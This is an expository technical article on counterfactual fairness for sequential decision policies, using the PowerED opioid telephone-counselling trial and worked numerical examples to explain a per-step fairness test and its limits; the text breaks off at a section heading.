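# Counterfactual Fairness of Sequential Policies: Testing at Every Time Step Whether a Sensitive Attribute Changes an Action's Probability

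## Repeated decisions, causal models and counterfactuals

A decision that software makes about a person is counterfactually fair if every possible choice would have had the same probability had the person's sensitive attribute been different. A sensitive attribute is a fixed characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not change how a person is treated. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed this criterion for single predictions, such as the accident rate behind an insurance price. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, extended it to systems that make repeated decisions about the same person, where one decision can change the person's situation before the next. Their motivating case is PowerED, a trial of telephone counselling for people at risk from prescription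 opioids.

### The PowerED trial

PowerED enrolled adults who came to two emergency departments in southeast Michigan with pain and reported some recent misuse of opioid painkillers. *Reducing Non-Medical Opioid Use*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry record, lists 459 participants in two arms. Both arms got pamphlets about opioid risk. One arm also had 12 weeks of telephone sessions, and each week a learning system chose the kind of session each patient got. The comparison arm got only the pamphlets. Wang and colleagues describe it as having weekly calls with a counsellor, but this contradicts the registry record.

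*An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's three options: a recorded call of under five minutes, a recorded call of five to ten minutes, and a 20-minute live call with a trained counsellor. Counsellors are scarce, and the system was meant to use their time where it did the most good.

The system got most of its information from the patients. The 228 patients in this arm received up to five automated monitoring calls a week about their pain and opioid use, and answered on their phone keypads about half the time. The system combined the answers on pain with the session number and three facts from enrolment (a misuse score, pain severity and the number of substances used). At the start of the trial, all three session types were equally likely. As results came in, the system shifted towards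 whichever type it predicted would lead to the lowest opioid risk, and it chose a recorded call over a live one if the recorded call looked as good. Over the whole trial, it chose a live call in 539 of 2,438 decisions, about 22%.

Ethnicity was not among the inputs, but it could still have affected the calls. Suppose two patients are in equal pain, but one belongs to a group that tends to understate pain, so she enters a 4 and the other enters a 6. Suppose also that live calls have so far helped most when reported pain was high, so the predicted benefit of a counsellor for the patient who entered 4 is no greater than that of a recording. Because the recording is cheaper and is chosen when the predicted benefits are equal, she gets the recording as a result of how her group talks about pain.

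Wang and colleagues give this account of Hispanic Americans, citing a 2016 review which found that they are more sensitive to pain yet report fewer pain conditions. *Does pain hurt more in Spanish?* (2023), a study of bilingual adults, offers some support. Hispanic-oriented participants reported less pain in English than in Spanish, and PowerED excluded people who could not communicate in English. But in *Pain Perception in Latino vs. Caucasian and Male vs. Female Patients* (2017), Latino participants reported more pain than Caucasian participants from the same standard stimulus. Only 10 patients in PowerED's learning arm were Hispanic, far too few to determine whether under-reporting occurred there. Under-reporting is best read as a mechanism that could operate in any system that relies on self-reports.

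### States, actions, rewards and policies

The *state* at week *t*, written Sₜ, is what the system observes about the patient that week. In their reanalysis of the trial, Wang and colleagues used two numbers as the state: pain intensity and pain interference, which is how much pain disrupts daily life. The *action* Aₜ is what the system does, here assigning a type of session. An assigned session was not always delivered, as patients completed only 316 of those 539 live calls. The *reward* Rₜ is the number the system is designed to maximise over time. PowerED scored each patient's opioid risk from 1 to 7, using answers about taking more pills than prescribed, taking other people's pills, and taking pills for problems like poor sleep or anxiety. Wang and colleagues define the reward as 7 minus that score, so a week without opioids has a reward of 6 and the worst possible week has a reward of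 0. The reward is therefore also self-reported, and Piette and colleagues think some patients probably understated their risks.

A *decision rule* gives the probability of each action at one step. It might give a patient who reports pain of 4 a 20% chance of a live call, and a patient who reports 8 a 60% chance. A *policy* is the sequence of decision rules, one for each week. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses the same definition and lets each rule depend on the *history*, Hₜ, which is everything observed and done so far. For a PowerED patient in week 3, the history contains the sensitive attribute Z, three weekly states, the two calls already assigned and the two rewards that followed.

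One policy is better than another if it has a higher *value*, which is the expected total of rewards under the policy, with later rewards counted less. If each week's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, a reward of 6 next week is worth 5.4 today. *Reinforcement learning* methods use experience to search for a high-value policy. PowerED learned online, on live patients, using a contextual bandit, a simple algorithm that treats each choice as a one-step problem and does not plan for how this week's call will change the choices available next month.

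Most research on fair policies instead uses recorded data, an approach called *offline reinforcement learning*. Wang and colleagues used 12 weeks of records from 207 PowerED patients to learn new policies without trying them on patients, which avoids exposing sick people to a bad policy. The policy that produced the records is called the *behaviour policy*, in this case PowerED's own algorithm. The records show only what followed the calls that the behaviour policy assigned, so they contain less information about live calls than about recorded ones. If the behaviour policy was unfair, its unfair choices are in the data too.

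### Structural causal models and the three steps of a counterfactual

Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, which they call seeing, doing and imagining. "Do Hispanic patients get fewer live calls?" is about seeing, and we can answer it from a table of records. "What would average risk be if everyone got a live call in week 1?" is about doing, and we could answer it with an experiment. "Would this patient, who got a recording, have got a counsellor had her ethnicity been different?" is about imagining, because it concerns what would have happened to one person under conditions that did not occur. Counterfactual fairness is defined by questions of this third kind.

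Answering them requires a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each observed variable from its direct causes and a noise term. The *noise term*, U, represents all unobserved causes. Given a value of U, the equations determine every observed variable.

Here is a model with a single equation and invented numbers. Let Z be 1 for patients in the group that understates pain and 0 for everyone else, and let reported pain be

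S = 6 − 2Z + U.

The typical patient outside the group reports 6, and the typical patient inside it reports 4. U is whatever makes an individual report more or less than is typical. For a patient in the group (Z = 1) who reports 5, the counterfactual is what she would have reported had she not belonged to it.

1. Infer the noise. The equation says 5 = 6 − 2 + U, so U = 1. She reports one point more than is usual for her group.
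2. Switch the attribute. Replace Z = 1 with Z = 0 and leave U alone.
3. Recompute. S = 6 − 0 + 1 = 7.

This procedure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who calls the steps abduction, action and prediction ("action" here does not mean an action taken by a policy). If the decision rule assigns a live call at reported pain of 6 or more, this patient gets a recording in the actual world and a live call with a counsellor in the counterfactual one.

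The first step gave a single value for U because there was one unknown and one equation. In richer models, the evidence may only narrow U to a range of values, some more likely than others. The answer is then a distribution over counterfactual reports instead of the single number 7.

A worse difficulty is justifying the choice of equation. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data. In the toy model, suppose U is symmetric around zero and enters with a minus sign for patients in the group, so that they report 4 − U while everyone else still reports 6 + U. Each group then has exactly the same distribution of pain reports as before, and no survey or experiment could tell the two models apart. But the patient who reports 5 now has U = −1,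 and her counterfactual report is 5, not 7. The live-call rule therefore treated her unfairly under the first model but not under the second. Kusner and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual model that has passed every available test is still a conjecture, to be revised if someone measures a previously hidden variable.

### The contextual Markov decision process

Modelling a 12-week trial takes more than one equation, and the usual framework is the *contextual Markov decision process*. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it for problems in which a fixed fact about a person or place governs how everything else evolves. One of its examples is blood sugar in diabetes patients, which behaves differently depending on age and sex. Each value of the context has its own rules for how states and rewards arise, but the possible states and actions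 are the same for all. The paper mostly studies contexts that the learner cannot observe and has to infer, such as the age of an anonymous website visitor. In the fairness work, the context is the sensitive attribute, which is recorded in the data.

A causal graph of the process has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The sensitive attribute Z points to every state and every reward, and also to the actions if the behaviour policy used it. Within a week, the state points to the action, and both point to the reward. The state and action also point to the next week's state, so this week's pain and this week's call both affect next week's pain. No observed variable points to Z, since a counselling call does not change anyone's ethnicity. Each variable also has its own noise term.

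Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, write the same picture as equations. With the weeks numbered to match, they are:

- next state: Sₜ₊₁ = f(Z, Sₜ, Aₜ, noise)
- reward: Rₜ = g(Z, Sₜ, Aₜ, noise)
- action in the recorded data: Aₜ = π(Z, Sₜ, noise)

The first week's state has its own equation, which contains only Z and noise. So the whole trial is a structural causal model, and the three steps apply to it as they did to the single equation, except that there is more noise to infer.

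The arrows that are missing from the graph matter as much as the ones in it, and they amount to two assumptions.

One assumption is that there are no hidden common causes, meaning that, given the history, nothing outside the record influences both the action and what follows it. If human counsellors chose the calls, they would probably violate this assumption. A counsellor who heard distress in a patient's voice might assign a live session, and the distress would also predict a bad week, but the data would show only a live call followed by a bad week. Wang and colleagues say that PowerED satisfies the assumption automatically, since an algorithm chose the calls using only recorded information. This is a good argument if the history contains everything the algorithm used. But PowerED's algorithm also used the misuse score from enrolment and the number of substances a patient used, and the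 reanalysis's two-number state includes neither. A high misuse score could plausibly have influenced the choice of calls and also predicted later risk. Past rewards in the history will carry some of that information, but hardly all of it.

The other is the Markov property (the "Markov" in the name), which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state, the action and the attribute. If two patients of the same ethnicity both report pain of 6 this week and get the same call, their forecasts for next week must be identical, even if one patient's pain has fallen from 9 and the other's has risen from 3. People who have lived with back pain may doubt this, but the assumption lets the learner estimate one relation between this week and next and reuse it for every week. Without it, the learner would have to estimate a separate relation for every possible 12-week history,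 and 207 patients would not be enough.

Wang and colleagues also require the noise terms to be independent of one another. This rules out, for example, a patient whose temperament leads her to play down her pain every week, unless the state captures this habit.

### Counterfactual fairness for a single decision

Kusner and colleagues wrote their definition for one prediction about one person, and they motivate it with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one ethnic group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour will overcharge that group, even if its data doesn't include ethnicity. The car's colour plays the same role here as reported pain does in the pain example.

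Leaving ethnicity out of the calculation made the price unfair, and the insurer can fix this by including it. If colour preference is the sum of ethnicity and aggressiveness, X = Z + U, then an insurer that knows both X and Z can subtract Z from X and price on aggressiveness alone. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model an ordinary regression on both variables does this.

Their definition covers all such cases. Let X be the person's observed features and Ŷ the prediction or decision. Kusner and colleagues write A for the sensitive attribute; with Z in its place, so that A can go on meaning an action, the decision is counterfactually fair if

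P(Ŷ(Z←z, U) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(Z←z′, U) = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every outcome y and every other value z′ that the attribute can take. The expression Ŷ(Z←z′, U) means the decision that results when someone sets the attribute to z′ and recomputes everything downstream of it with the same noise. What stands to the right of the bar is identical on the two sides: these are the facts about the actual person, and they serve to infer U. The only difference between the sides is the switch.

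The rule that assigns a live call at reported pain of 6 fails this test because, for the patient who reported 5, the probability of getting a counsellor is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. A rule that assigns a live call whenever U is at least zero passes, because U is the same in both worlds. More generally, any decision that depends only on things the attribute does not cause is counterfactually fair.

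The counterfactual test compares each patient with herself, but the second rule can look unfair to an auditor who compares different patients with the same pain score. Another patient who also reports 5 but does not belong to the group has U = −1, so he gets a recording while the first patient gets a counsellor. To the auditor, the two differ only in ethnicity and get different treatment. Kusner and colleagues work through a case just like this one and explain that the two people being compared also have different noise.

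It differs from a comparison of group rates for the same reason. Demographic parity, the best-known criterion of that kind, requires only that each outcome be equally common in every group, so a rule can satisfy it on average while wronging half the people and favouring the other half. Researchers disagree about how much the two criteria differ in practice. Rosenblatt (2022) argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that they are nearly equivalent, and Silva (2024) disputes this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*.

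Kusner and colleagues tested the definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from an entrance exam and earlier college grades. One of their fair predictors follows the three steps almost literally. It estimates each student's exam score and college grades from race and sex alone, subtracts these estimates from the actual values, and uses the differences to predict first-year grades. It was slightly less accurate than the alternatives, with a typical error of 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex, and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex. When they switched students' race in a simulated version of the data, the predictions of both other models shifted, though less for the model without race and sex. Switching sex changed little because sex had hardly any effect on the scores. These results assume that their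 causal model of law students is true, and any such check needs the same kind of assumption.

A law student gets one prediction, but by week 5 a PowerED patient has already had four calls, which may have depended on her ethnicity and have already affected her pain. The 2017 formula has no term for past actions, so a version for policies must specify whether changing the attribute also changes those four calls or leaves them as they were.

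## How the per-step test is defined

To test a policy in week 5, Wang and colleagues keep the patient's four recorded calls as they were, switch her sensitive attribute, and recompute the pain scores she would have reported over the five weeks. They then compare her resulting chances of each type of call in week 5 with her actual chances. A policy is counterfactually fair if the chances match in every week. *PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python library that estimates how far a policy departs from this standard.

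### The definition

The formal statement begins with one person's history at step *t*:

hₜ = {z, s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁}

Small letters stand for recorded values. The decision rule πₜ is counterfactually fair at step *t* if

P(Aₜ(Z←z′, Ūₜ(hₜ)) = a) = P(Aₜ(Z←z, Ūₜ(hₜ)) = a)

for every value z′ that the attribute can take and every action a. A policy is counterfactually fair if the equation holds at every *t*.

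Ūₜ(hₜ) lists the noise values that the history implies, one for each state up to step *t* and one for each reward up to step *t* − 1. The bar means "everything so far". Aₜ(Z←z′, Ūₜ(hₜ)) is the action that πₜ would pick for a person with attribute z′ and the same noise and past actions. The past actions do not appear separately in the formula, but Zhang and colleagues, who adopt the definition unchanged, state that the counterfactual person follows the observed sequence of actions.

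Ūₜ excludes the random draw that πₜ uses to pick an action, and P is the probability over that draw. For example, if πₜ gives a patient a 20% chance of a live call, the draw determines whether she gets one.

The right-hand side is simpler than it looks. Since z is the person's real attribute, combining it with the noise from her own history just reproduces that history. The right-hand side is therefore the probability that πₜ gives to action a for this person as she is. The left-hand side applies the same rule to a counterfactual history h′ₜ, which contains z′, the recomputed states and rewards, and the original actions. So the test comes down to

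πₜ(a | h′ₜ) = πₜ(a | hₜ).

The sensitive attribute must not change the probability of any action. A rule fails if it keeps the chance of a live call at 20% whatever the patient's ethnicity but gives one group long recordings and the other short ones. If the attribute has four values, such as four levels of education, there are three counterfactual histories to check.

Some rules can be shown to pass without causal modelling. A rule that picks a session type at random with fixed odds is fair, and so is one that assigns a counsellor every third week, because neither uses anything that differs between hₜ and h′ₜ. Most useful rules respond to the patient's state, so testing them requires working out the counterfactual states.

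### A three-step example

One of the simulated environments in Wang and colleagues' paper is simple enough to work through by hand. The state is a single number, the actions are 0 and 1, and Z is 0 or 1. A parameter controls how strongly the attribute affects the states. With that parameter at 1, the first state is −0.3 + Z + U, and each later state depends on the previous state S, the previous action and the attribute:

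| | Next state after action 1 | Next state after action 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | −0.7 + 0.5S + U | −0.9 + 0.2S + U |
| Z = 1 | 0.5 + 0.8S + U | −0.1 + 0.5S + U |

U takes a new value at each step.

For example, a rule might ignore Z and take action 1 whenever the state is at least 0. Under this rule, a person with Z = 0 and noise values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 has a first state of −0.3 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.2, so she gets action 1. Her second state is −0.7 + 0.1 + 0.2 = −0.4 and her third is −0.9 − 0.08 + 0.4 = −0.58, so she gets action 0 both times.

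An auditor who has the equations and the record, but not the noise, can recover the noise by subtraction. The first value is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the other two come out the same way. The auditor then sets Z to 1 and runs the equations again with the same noise and the recorded actions:

- The first state is −0.3 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.2.
- The second, after the recorded action 1, is 0.5 + 0.96 + 0.2 = 1.66.
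- The third, after the recorded action 0, is −0.1 + 0.83 + 0.4 = 1.13.

| Step | Actual state | Actual action | Counterfactual state | Counterfactual action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | pass |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.66 | 1 | fail |
| 3 | −0.58 | 0 | 1.13 | 1 | fail |

The rule never uses Z, but it fails because the states depend on Z.

The pass at step 1 applies only to this person. Someone with a first noise value of 0 would have a first state of −0.3 with Z = 0 and 0.7 with Z = 1, and so would get different actions. So would anyone whose first noise value lies between −0.7 and 0.3, which is about 38% of people if the noise follows a standard normal distribution. A rule is fair only if the equation holds for every history that can arise, so one history where it fails is enough to show that the rule is unfair.

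The auditor compares the same two histories whichever of the two worlds is real. For example, a person might have Z = 1, states of 1.2, 1.66 and 1.13, and recorded actions 1 and 0 at the first two steps. Subtraction gives the same three noise values, and switching Z to 0 gives states of 0.2, −0.4 and −0.58.

At step 3, the counterfactual person is in state 1.13 after getting action 0 in state 1.66, although this rule would never have given her action 0 in that state. If the second action had been allowed to change, she would have got action 1, and her third state would have been 0.5 + 1.328 + 0.4 = 2.228. Wang and colleagues deliberately combine the counterfactual states with the actions from the actual world.

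### Why the history must determine the noise

The auditor could recover the noise because each state left only one possible value for it. Wang and colleagues formally assume that, given the equations, the history fixes every noise value exactly. Without this assumption, Ūₜ(hₜ) would stand for many possible lists of numbers, and the left-hand side of the definition would have no single value.

Rounding is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a patient's pain is 6 − 1.5Z + U and she enters the nearest whole number. If she has Z = 1 and enters 5, her U is between 0 and 1. With Z = 0, her pain would have been between 6 and 7, so she would have entered 6 if U is below 0.5 and 7 otherwise. If the rule assigns a live call at 7 or above, it treated her fairly in the first case and unfairly in the second, and we can't tell from her record which case is hers.

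When several values of U fit the evidence, Kusner and colleagues' single-decision definition averages over them. A test for policies could do the same, but averages can hide unfairness. Suppose a rule gives a live call with probability 50% at a reported 5, 20% at 6 and 80% at 7. A patient reports 5, but in the counterfactual world she would have reported 6 or 7, depending on which half of its range U falls in. If the two halves are equally likely, her average counterfactual chance of a live call is 50%, the same as her actual chance. The rule therefore passes the averaged test, even though her counterfactual chance is either 20% or 80% and so differs from her actual chance whichever value of U is true.

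Zhang and colleagues meet the requirement by assuming that each component of the state, and the reward, depends on a single noise number and strictly increases with it, so two different noise values can never produce the same state from the same past. Whole-number pain scores technically violate this assumption. This probably matters little when the scale is fine and the rule responds gradually, but more when the scale is coarse. For example, if the state recorded only whether a patient was in severe pain, a wide range of noise values could produce a "yes".

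Another approach is to draw new noise for the counterfactual world instead of reusing the old noise. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) does this for single predictions. It holds a person's hidden background fixed, redraws the remaining noise, and requires that switching the attribute make no further difference to the prediction, so the analyst doesn't have to recover the noise that produced a particular observation. However, the paper notes that the model generally no longer reproduces the facts, because "switching" the attribute to the value it already has can change the person's features. In the three-step example, a new draw with Z still at 0 would almost certainly give states other than 0.2, −0.4 and −0.58. The test would then compare two people who share a background, and the right-hand side of the definition would no longer describe how the policy treated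 this patient.

### Equal probabilities and identical actions

The definition allows a patient with a 20% chance of a live call in both worlds to get the call in one and not in the other. For single decisions, Kusner and colleagues consider requiring the actual and counterfactual decisions to be the same with probability 1. They decide against this stricter requirement because they think it is unclear whether adding an independent source of randomness to a decision would make it unfair. The two requirements are equivalent if the decision involves no randomness of its own, as with the rule in the three-step example.

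With randomness, two outcomes can have the same distribution without being equal. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) gives a model in which an outcome has the same distribution under both values of a variable, but the two outcomes are never equal. It also proves that equal distributions guarantee equal outcomes only if the evidence includes the outcome itself. To see why, suppose in the calls example that the evidence includes the fact that the patient got a counsellor this week. Given that evidence, her probability of a counsellor is 1 in the actual world, so equality requires it to be 1 in the other world too.

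The history hₜ stops just before the action at step *t*, so the per-step test requires only that changing the sensitive attribute leave the action's probability unchanged. Kusner and colleagues give a practical reason for leaving the decision out of the evidence, which is that there is no decision to learn from while someone is still designing the rule. An individual patient may find this unsatisfying. If she got a recording under a fair randomised rule, the test does not imply that she would also have got one with a different ethnicity, only that her chance of getting one would have been the same.

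### Why past actions stay fixed

Wang and colleagues fix past actions mainly because the verdict on a policy would otherwise depend on the behaviour policy, which produced the records. For instance, suppose a new decision rule takes over at step 3 of the three-step example and chooses action 1 only when the state is at least 2. In the actual world the state is −0.58, so the rule chooses action 0.

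If past actions can change in the counterfactual world, the auditor has to know how they were chosen. Suppose the behaviour policy took action 1 whenever the state was at least 0. Then the second action would have been 1 in the counterfactual world, the third state would have been 2.228, and the new rule would fail. If the behaviour policy instead followed a fixed schedule of action 1 and then action 0, the second action would have stayed at 0, the third state would have been 1.13, and the new rule would pass. The results differ even though the person, the record and the rule under test are the same. If past actions are held fixed, the counterfactual third state is 1.13 under either behaviour policy, and the rule passes.

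Changing the past actions would also reintroduce uncertainty about the noise. PowerED picked calls at random, with chances that shifted over time. Software could do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and assigning a live call if the number is below the patient's chance of getting one. Suppose a patient's chance last week was 20% and she got a recording, so the number was between 0.2 and 1. In the counterfactual world, she would have reported more pain, and her chance would have been 60%. A number between 0.2 and 0.6 would then have brought a live call, and one between 0.6 and 1 a recording. Last week's counterfactual call is therefore equally likely to be live or recorded. Each further week could add another uncertain call, and the auditor would again have to average over many possible histories.

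Researchers who study single decisions also hold some variables fixed when they switch the attribute, usually because they think those variables are a legitimate basis for the decision. Kusner and colleagues describe a variant of their definition in which the analyst decides which causal paths from the attribute to the decision are unfair and keeps every feature not on those paths at its observed value. *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) fixes all the direct causes of the outcome other than the sensitive attribute. In its recruitment example, switching an applicant's gender might change their given name but not their education, because education directly affects job performance.

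The per-step test has the form of a definition of this kind, with past actions in place of education. The test is meant to judge πₜ, which did not choose the past actions, so it holds them fixed without assuming they were fair.

### A version that covers every past

In a supplement, Wang and colleagues give a stricter definition, which requires the same action probabilities for every possible sequence of past actions. A patient in week 12 has one of 2,048 possible sequences if there are two actions to choose from each week, or one of 177,147 with PowerED's three session types.

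At a minimum, the auditor has to repeat the comparison under each alternative past, asking what this patient's chances would be in each world if she had had, for example, eleven live calls, or ten and a recording. Most of these pasts won't match any patient in the data, so the results depend heavily on the equations being right for histories where no one has checked them. A rule that passes the ordinary test at every conceivable history would also pass this one, because each of these pasts could be some patient's actual record. This test is more demanding for rules that pass the ordinary one only at the kinds of history the behaviour policy tends to produce.

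In its strongest form, the requirement also says that an action's probability must be the same whichever earlier actions were taken, which limits the policy much more. If a patient's pain has fallen after two live calls with a counsellor, a sensible policy may move her to recordings and give the counsellor's time to someone else. Under this requirement, her chance of a third live call would have to be what it would have been if she had received two recordings and stayed in pain. The policy could use only those aspects of her condition that no earlier call had affected. Responding to the results of earlier actions is the main reason to use a sequential policy, so a policy that met this requirement would lose most of its advantage over a plan fixed in advance.

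### When a policy inherits an unfair past

The ordinary definition has a drawback too. Suppose a clinic's old software assigned first-week calls by ethnicity, so that one group spoke to a counsellor and the other heard a recording. New software takes over in week 2 and, for continuity, gives every patient the same type of call as the week before.

The new software passes the test every week. For example, a patient got a recording in week 1. To test week 2, the auditor switches her ethnicity but keeps the recorded call in her history, so the counterfactual patient also gets another recording. The same happens every week after that. But if this patient had belonged to the other group, she would have had a counsellor every week.

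A reasonable defence of this result is that the old software was unfair and the test would have caught it in week 1. If the clinic submits the whole 12-week sequence of decision rules as one policy, that policy fails. The new software passes only as a separate policy that starts in week 2. A clinic could exploit this by replacing its software after the unfair decisions and submitting only the replacement, so an auditor should ask when a policy started and who made the decisions before that.

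Economists have described the same pattern in hiring. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, recounts an example by Bohren, Hull and Imas in which an observer sees only the second stage of hiring, which consists of the candidates' evaluations and the decisions that follow. This stage treats men and women equally, but the whole process still discriminates against women, because a fair overall result would have required the second stage to disadvantage men. Bohren, Hull and Imas call this systemic discrimination and distinguish it from direct discrimination, which occurs at a given stage. The per-step test measures only direct discrimination.

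The test also rules out the most obvious remedy, which is for the new software to give counsellors to members of the wronged group who had started with a recording. This would fail because switching a patient's ethnicity while keeping her recorded call would change her chance of getting a counsellor. A rule that put everyone who had started with a recording at the front of the queue would pass. It would help the wronged patients without using ethnicity, but would also move up anyone who had got a recording for some other reason.

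### Policies that run from the first step

If a policy has made all the decisions itself and passes the test at every step, fixing the past actions makes no difference. The proof below is not in Wang and colleagues' paper, but it uses little beyond their definition.

The claim concerns one person, with all the noise in her states and rewards held fixed. If the policy passes the test at every history she could reach in either world, and its random draws are independent of that noise, then every sequence of actions has the same probability in both worlds. The draws are independent of the noise if they come from a random number generator.

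1. Before the first action there are no past actions to hold fixed. The two histories differ only in the attribute and the first state, and π₁ passes the test, so each first action has the same probability in both worlds.
2. Suppose the claim holds for sequences of *t* − 1 actions, and take any such sequence that can occur. In each world, the person reaches step *t* with the same noise and these same past actions. Those are exactly the two histories that the test compares at step *t*. Since πₜ passes, each action at step *t* has the same probability in both worlds.
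3. The probability of a sequence of *t* actions is the probability of its first *t* − 1 actions multiplied by the probability of the last one given those. Both factors are the same in the two worlds, so the product is too.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 extends the claim from one week to all 12. The patient's pain scores may differ between the two worlds every week, but each possible series of calls has the same probability in both. If the software also turns the same probabilities and the same random number into the same call, the counterfactual calls will match the recorded ones, even if the auditor lets past actions change.

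So fixing past actions affects the verdict in only two situations. One is when the history is inherited from another policy, as at the clinic. This is common in research. For example, a new policy tested directly on PowerED's records is tested on calls that PowerED's own algorithm chose, so every history from the second week on is inherited. Once the new policy treats new patients from their first week, the proof applies to it.

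The other situation is a policy that has already failed at an earlier step. In the three-step example, the rule fails at step 2, so its actions from then on would have differed between the worlds. Because the test fixes past actions, the counterfactual state of 1.13 at step 3 comes from a history that the rule would not have produced. The first failure is enough to make the policy unfair, but results at later steps, and any score that counts failed steps, depend partly on the convention of fixing past actions.

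The proof also requires the probabilities to match exactly. *Compounding Injustice* (2020), a paper on criminal justice, warns that methods which look for discrimination in separate decisions can miss bias that builds up over many. In its example, discrimination against women is nearly undetectable at any single stage of a company's hiring or promotion, but the executive team still has little diversity. The same can happen with weekly calls. Suppose a patient has no chance of a live call in any week, but would have had a 2% chance each week with a different ethnicity. That gap would be hard to detect in any one week, but over 12 weeks it would have given her about a 22% chance of speaking to a counsellor at least once, instead of no chance.

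## Why a fairness test for single decisions is not enough

By week 5 of a trial like PowerED, a patient's ethnicity can affect her chance of a live call in four ways:

- The decision rule can use ethnicity as an input.
- Ethnicity can affect the pain she reports this week, for example through how her group talks about pain.
- It can have affected her pain in earlier weeks, which carries over into this week's pain.
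- It can have affected which calls she got in earlier weeks, and those calls may have changed her pain.

Week 1 has no earlier weeks, so ethnicity can affect the decision only through the rule's inputs and the first pain score. A one-time decision, such as a loan approval, also has no earlier steps, and most methods for counterfactual fairness deal only with such decisions.

The three-step example shows how much the past can add. The person had Z = 0 and a third state of −0.58. Had Z been 1 from the start, the third state would have been 1.13 with the same past actions, or 2.23 if those actions could change too. Setting Z to 1 only in the equation for the third step, with everything earlier left as recorded, raises the state to just 0.10. The past therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between −0.58 and 2.23.

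The effect can also build up. If everyone in that example got action 1 at every step, the average gap between the two groups would grow from 1 at the first step to about 3.7 at the twelfth, because part of the gap at each step carries over to the next.

### Leaving the attribute out of the inputs

The simplest remedy is to leave ethnicity out of the decision rule's inputs. This is enough for a single decision if ethnicity doesn't affect any of the remaining inputs, but with repeated decisions that has to be true every week. Suppose two ethnic groups report the same pain at enrolment, but the recorded calls are in English and help one group more because more of its members grew up speaking it. A rule that uses only pain passes the test in week 1. By week 5 the calls have lowered that group's pain more, so the same rule fails.

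A longer history also makes a hidden attribute easier to guess. In the three-step example, someone who knows the equations can guess Z correctly from the first state 69% of the time. After one more step with action 1, this rises to about 79%.

Guessing Z can also increase a policy's reward. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues that the example comes from, choosing action 1 over action 0 adds 0.5 + 0.7S − Z to that step's reward. For a person in state 0, action 1 therefore adds 0.5 if Z = 0 and subtracts 0.5 if Z = 1. A policy without access to Z will get more reward if it uses the states to guess Z, and reinforcement learning favours policies that get more reward.

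Zhang and colleagues point out that the rewards can also carry information about the sensitive attribute. If one group under-reports its opioid use, the calls that its members received most often will appear more effective than they were, and a policy learned from those records will assign too many of them. Removing ethnicity from the inputs does not correct the error in the rewards.

### Comparing groups at a single step

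Another remedy is to correct the states before the rule uses them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) developed such a method, FLAP (Fair Learning through Data Preprocessing), in *On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing*. They give the example of a girl who scores 85 on an admissions test but would have scored 95 if she had grown up as a boy, with the schooling her family gave its sons.

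FLAP estimates the counterfactual score from group averages. For a person with feature x and attribute z, the estimate under another value z′ is

x − E(X | Z = z) + E(X | Z = z′),

where E(X | Z = z) is the average of the feature in group z. If girls average 70 and boys average 80, the girl's counterfactual score is 85 − 70 + 80 = 95. FLAP then averages her actual and counterfactual scores, weighting each by the size of the group. If half the applicants are girls, her corrected score is 90. Had she been a boy with 95, the same calculation would have given 85 for the other world and 90 again for the corrected score. A rule that uses only corrected scores therefore treats her the same way in both worlds.

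This works if the noise has the same effect in each group, so that a girl who is 15 points above the girls' average would also have been 15 points above the boys'. In the paper's loan example, incomes can be more spread out in one racial group than in the other, so the assumption fails. For such cases, FLAP has a second version that preserves a person's rank. An applicant at the 80th percentile of her group gets the income at the 80th percentile of the other. This version requires only that more noise push the feature in the same direction in every group.

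Wang and colleagues explain that applying FLAP afresh at each step of a sequence falls short because every state contains the effects of the attribute on the states before it. They don't work through a case, but their simulated environment makes it easy to do so. Its behaviour policy ignores the state and takes action 1 for about 20% of people with Z = 0 and 80% of people with Z = 1. At the second step, the average state is then −0.94 for Z = 0 and 0.90 for Z = 1, so FLAP adds 1.84 to the state of everyone with Z = 0. For the person in the example, whose second state was −0.4, this gives 1.44 instead of the correct value, 1.66.

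The error is much larger than 0.22 for other people. Suppose another person with Z = 0 also has a second state of −0.4, but she started at −1 and then got action 0. Her noise values are −0.7 and 0.7, so with Z = 1 she would have started at 0 and moved to 0.6. FLAP's estimate for her is again 1.44. The rank version can't distinguish the two people either, because they belong to the same group and are in the same state. They differ only in how they reached that state, which neither version uses.

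The estimate also depends on how the behaviour policy treated everyone else. If the policy had chosen action 1 half the time for both groups, the gap between the averages would have been 1.56, and FLAP would have put the first person's counterfactual state at 1.16, even though her own record would have been the same. The per-step definition holds past actions fixed to avoid this kind of dependence, but using group averages reintroduces it.

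### Switching the attribute only in the latest step

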